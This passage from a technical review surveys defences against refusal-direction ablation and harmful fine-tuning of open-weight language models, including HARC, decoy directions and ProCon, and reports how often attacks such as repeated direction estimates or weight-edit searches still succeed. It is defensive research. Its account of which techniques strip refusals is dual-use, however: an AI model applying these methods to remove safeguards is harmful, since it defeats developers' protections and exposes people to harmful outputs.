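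GPT-4o wrote the refusals for 4,289 harmful requests, and the researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then searched each finished model for the direction whose permanent removal reduced refusals most while leaving the model's text reasonably coherent. The table gives the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after the removal.

| Model | Ordinary version | Version trained on longer refusals |
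|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The ordinary models lost 78 to 80 percentage points, while the retrained ones lost 3 to 9. Retraining lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Removing the direction afterwards lowered the retrained Llama's score by another 4.6 points and the smaller retrained Qwen's by 5.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for the ordinary versions. In those two models, refusal seems to have become harder to separate from general ability.

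It is less clear that the length of the refusals was the cause, because Abu Shairah and colleagues compared their models with the original chat models, not with models trained to give short refusals to the same requests. Extra safety training can help by itself, as it did for Gemma in the ReFAT experiments. The judge scored whether an answer was safe, so a model could pass by writing the neutral overview without ever reaching the refusal. The researchers did not measure over-refusal.

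They attribute the protection to harmful and harmless prompts staying further apart in activation space after the removal. Their figures for Llama 2 don't fit this explanation. The ordinary model mostly stopped refusing after the removal even though its two groups of prompts were still 83 units apart, which is further than the retrained model's groups were before the removal (75 units).

### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

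Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and others suppress the harm signal, as Chua and colleagues found with DAN and PAIR. Their defence, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), fine-tunes a model to produce both signals whenever a request is harmful. For each harmful request, it adds a penalty at selected layers:

penalty = max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *f*)

Here *h* is the activation's cosine similarity with the harm direction at the end of the request, *f* is its cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and *m* is a target. If the target were 0.4 and a harmful request scored 0.6 for harm but 0.1 for refusal, the penalty would be 0 + 0.3, and training would push the refusal signal up. On harmless requests, the penalty is max(0, *h*) + max(0, *f*), so training pushes both signals down.

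HARC applies the same penalties to the beginning of the model's answer, since with some jailbreaks the harm isn't apparent until the model starts writing. It also trains on written refusals and penalises changes in how the model answers harmless requests.

The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals. Each harm score is an average harmfulness rating over four jailbreaks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Chua and colleagues call these scores attack success rates, though they are not shares of requests. The last three columns give the share of safe XSTest questions that the model refused.

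| Model | Harm, original | Harm, ordinary fine-tuning | Harm, HARC | Refused, original | Refused, ordinary fine-tuning | Refused, HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | not tested | 0.06 | 4.8% | not tested | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.52 | not tested | 0.15 | 0.4% | not tested | 3.5% |

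Average scores on five capability tests changed by at most 1.3 points. The claim that HARC does not increase over-refusal holds for the two smaller models but not for the larger ones. On a second over-refusal test, Qwen 72B's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

Much of the improvement came from parts of HARC other than the coupling. Training on refusals while penalising changes on harmless requests lowered Llama 8B's harm score on three of the jailbreaks from 0.49 to 0.23. Adding the coupling penalties lowered it further to 0.12.

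CodeAttack remained the hardest jailbreak to stop. HARC lowered Llama 8B's score on it only from 0.35 to 0.29, because CodeAttack suppresses both signals and left HARC little to strengthen. Adding a round of preference training after HARC reduced the score to 0.06, but the same combination made Qwen 7B less safe on average than HARC alone did.

These tests cover only attackers who send prompts. HARC brings the harm and refusal directions closer together in the layers it trains, so erasing one of them might also weaken the other. Chua and colleagues did not test whether their models still refuse harmful requests after ablation.

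### Decoys for the attacker to find

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO) leaves the refusal mechanism in place and tries to make difference-in-means find a different direction. DDO edits a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little to the model. Each edited neuron responds to the refusal signal by writing a large vector, the decoy, perpendicular to the refusal direction. When the signal is strong, the decoy grows roughly with the square of the signal, so harmful requests produce much larger decoys than harmless ones.

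Suppose the refusal part of the difference between the harmful and harmless averages has length 3, and the decoy adds a perpendicular part of length 30. The whole difference then has length √(9 + 900) ≈ 30.1. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only 3/30.1 ≈ 0.1, so an attacker who computes this difference mostly finds the decoy.

Refusal can still fail when the estimate is misleading, because erasing the difference between two averages makes them equal at that point in the model, whatever the difference consists of. The defence must therefore also depend on how the later layers respond. The experiments support this. Ablation succeeded on 85% of harmful requests in the undefended Llama 3 8B, 72% when the decoys pointed in random perpendicular directions, and only 1.8% after the researchers optimised the decoys. They simulated the attack during training and adjusted the decoys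 until ablation barely changed the model's output, while preserving the model's usual behaviour on harmful and harmless requests.

Across six model families, DDO lowered the success rate of standard ablation from 67–91% to 0–8%. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.3 points. The share of safe XSTest questions that the models answered changed by between −6.0 and +5.2 points. An optimisation run takes about two minutes on one GPU because it changes only the decoys and keeps the original weights fixed.

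The protection is much weaker against an attacker who repeats the ablation. When the researchers estimated a new direction after each ablation and erased all the directions together, attack success on Llama 3 8B reached 65%. In a related test, a model with one kind of decoy let through 4% of requests when the attacker erased one direction and 39% when the attacker erased sixteen. Adding more kinds of decoy helps only partly, because they share a limited total strength. If that strength is *B* and the defender divides it equally among *k* decoys, each has strength *B*/√*k*, so each of four decoys is half as strong as a single decoy. In the experiments, using four kinds instead of one raised the success of single-direction attacks from 10% to 27%.

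*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal differently, by replacing the activations that cause refusal with random stand-ins and correcting the later weights so that the model should behave as before. After the refusal direction was removed, the protected Llama 3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than an unprotected copy. Gemma 2 9B gained 14.70 points, with a larger loss of usefulness, but its rate of harmful output stayed about the same. The extra refusals therefore seem to have replaced answers that were already harmless.

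### How fine-tuning moves the signal

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a particular task. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on reasoning problems and everyday dialogues, and recomputed the refusal direction as training went on. The direction drifted in all three models. It moved fastest during the first pass through the data, when the weights were probably changing most, and the drift was large in the layers near the output. The models also became much less safe, although the fine-tuning wasn't intended to reduce safety.

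Their method, ProCon, penalises changes in how far the activations extend along the original refusal direction:

total loss = task loss + *α* × sum of |*z* − *z*₀|

For each answer token and layer, *z*₀ is the projection before fine-tuning, *z* is the current projection, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty throughout training made the models worse at the new task, so Du and colleagues applied it only at the start, when the drift is fastest, and then trained normally. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data. The table gives attack success rates averaged over six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks.

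| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |
| Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Task accuracy, early penalty and safety examples | 67.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |

The penalty barely reduced task accuracy. With safety examples but no penalty, attacks on Llama 2 still succeeded 35.3% of the time, so the two measures work better together. The combination also remained fairly effective when Llama 2's training data included 100 harmful examples, with attacks succeeding 15.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

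These results make drift a plausible cause of the lost refusals but don't establish that it is the main one. SWAT, an earlier method, shifts more of the learning to parts of the model where changes do less harm to safety, without constraining the refusal direction. With the same safety examples, it reached 11.0% in Llama 3, close to ProCon's 9.2%. A penalty along a random direction would be a useful control, because any limit on how far a model can change might preserve some of its refusals.

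Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, studied a more hostile case, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success to between 68% and 75% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, they found that harmful requests activated the original cone of refusal directions less and less as training went on. The cone also rotated, and the training updates fell increasingly within it.

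RefusalGuard freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its activations instead. It penalises the squared length of the part of each edit that lies in the space spanned by the cone. If an activation had three numbers and that space covered the first two, the penalty for an edit of (1, 2, 5) would be 1² + 2² = 5, and the change to the third number would not add to it.

With RefusalGuard, attack success stayed between 0.9% and 3.0%. It was 21.5% to 30.0% with Circuit Breakers and 10.5% to 17.5% with RepBend, two general methods that train a model to alter its activations on harmful content. The drawback was that scores on mathematics, instruction-following and reasoning tests were 6 to 10 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

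Asif and Amiri also list a second safety measure, apparently the share of answers that received the highest harmfulness score, which ranges from 21% to 35% for the protected models. That is hard to reconcile with an attack success rate of 3% or less. The attack success rate is the share of answers that did not count as refusals, so some answers may have contained both a refusal and harmful content.

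Both methods work only if the person fine-tuning the model applies the penalty. They suit a company that adapts a model for its own use or fine-tunes hosted models for customers, but someone who wants to remove the safeguards can leave the penalty out.

### Results from other teams

Kuo and colleagues tested defences built to stop attackers from retraining Llama 3.1 8B, and reported attack success rates for both harmful fine-tuning and removal of a refusal direction. Removal still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with these defences, compared with 99% without one. Young cites this result in a review of earlier defences.

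| Defence | What it is meant to do | Harmful fine-tuning | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.6% | 99% |
| Vaccine | Make the model resist disturbances to its activations | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | Keep the model refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks | 50.4% | 83% |
| RepNoise | Protect the representations that safety depends on | 75.8% | 87% |
| SEAM | Make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities | 73.4% | 98% |

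Most of these defences did little even against the attack they were designed for. Their failure against removal is less surprising, because their developers assumed that an attacker would need to teach the model harmful behaviour. Kuo and colleagues point out that the model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

The 79% to 98% range overstates how often one edited model would comply, because it counts the best of up to 96 edits for each request. The scores also depended heavily on the experiment. With different training and a different judge, removal succeeded on 26% of requests from the same dataset against TAR and 73% against SEAM. A single edit chosen in advance succeeded on 6% against TAR and 58% against SEAM. TAR therefore offered some protection in that experiment, but its MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0%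 for the undefended model.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* makes a broader comparison, testing other teams' published versions of Llama 3 8B alongside its own. One of the other teams' versions used latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model against harmful changes to its activations. The first three result columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered.

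| Defence | One estimate of the direction | Repeated estimates, worst case | Automated search for weight edits | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | not given | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| LAT | 6.8% | not given | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

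All five defences look strong in the first result column, the test that studies of ablation usually report. Attack success was at least 58% against each of the four defences tested with repeated estimates. The automated search, which tries many weight edits and keeps the most successful, worked nearly as well against LAT and ReFAT as against the undefended model. The ReFAT model also answered far fewer safe questions than its developers' results suggest. The table includes the researchers' own defence, so the results for the other defences are more independent.

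Results for the same defence can also conflict. The published RepBend model answered 98.4% of the safe questions, but when Chua and colleagues applied RepBend to Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 87.8% of them. Their results for conditional steering (CAST) were also less favourable than the developers'. CAST lowered Llama's average harm score under jailbreaks only from 0.43 to 0.36 and raised refusals of safe questions from 10.9% to 28.3%. In both cases, a different base model or unsuitable settings could explain the gap, but someone adopting a defence would face the same difficulty in getting it to work on their own model.

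Recent open-weight models, including those released in 2026, do not consistently resist the removal of refusal better than their predecessors, according to Young.

### Other ways to find the signal, and retraining

A defence against difference-in-means changes the result of only that calculation, so an attacker can use another method, such as the gradient search that found concept cones. Some newer methods don't estimate a direction at all and instead adjust the weights to stop the model refusing. A decoy can dominate the difference between two averages without misleading a search that checks whether the model still refuses. DDO is especially exposed to such searches because it deliberately leaves the real refusal mechanism intact. Young warns that defences built around estimating a direction may become less useful as these methods spread, and recommends testing defences against removal by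 optimisation.

The developer also has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, while an attacker can study the released model for as long as they like. *Decoy Direction Optimization* tested 14 other ways to protect a finished model. Several were simple linear changes, such as rotating the refusal direction, and attackers who recomputed the direction on the altered model still succeeded 68% to 92% of the time.

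Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, and a defence against ablation doesn't necessarily protect against harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues' abliteration-resistant tuning left the success rate of harmful fine-tuning in Llama 3.1 8B at about 77%, the same as with no defence. Combining it with TAR lowered that rate to 43%, but removing the refusal direction still worked 67% of the time. DDO's threat model excludes fine-tuning.

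HARC was no harder to undo than ordinary refusal training. About 160 harmful examples returned Llama 3.1 8B to its original behaviour under attack, while Circuit Breakers partly resisted up to about 400. Chua and colleagues think this is because HARC changes only a small part of activation space. The narrow change helps preserve the model's other abilities but leaves an attacker less to reverse.

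Kuo and colleagues argue that lasting protection for open-weight models will require removing harmful knowledge, because a defence that only makes the model refuse leaves that knowledge recoverable.
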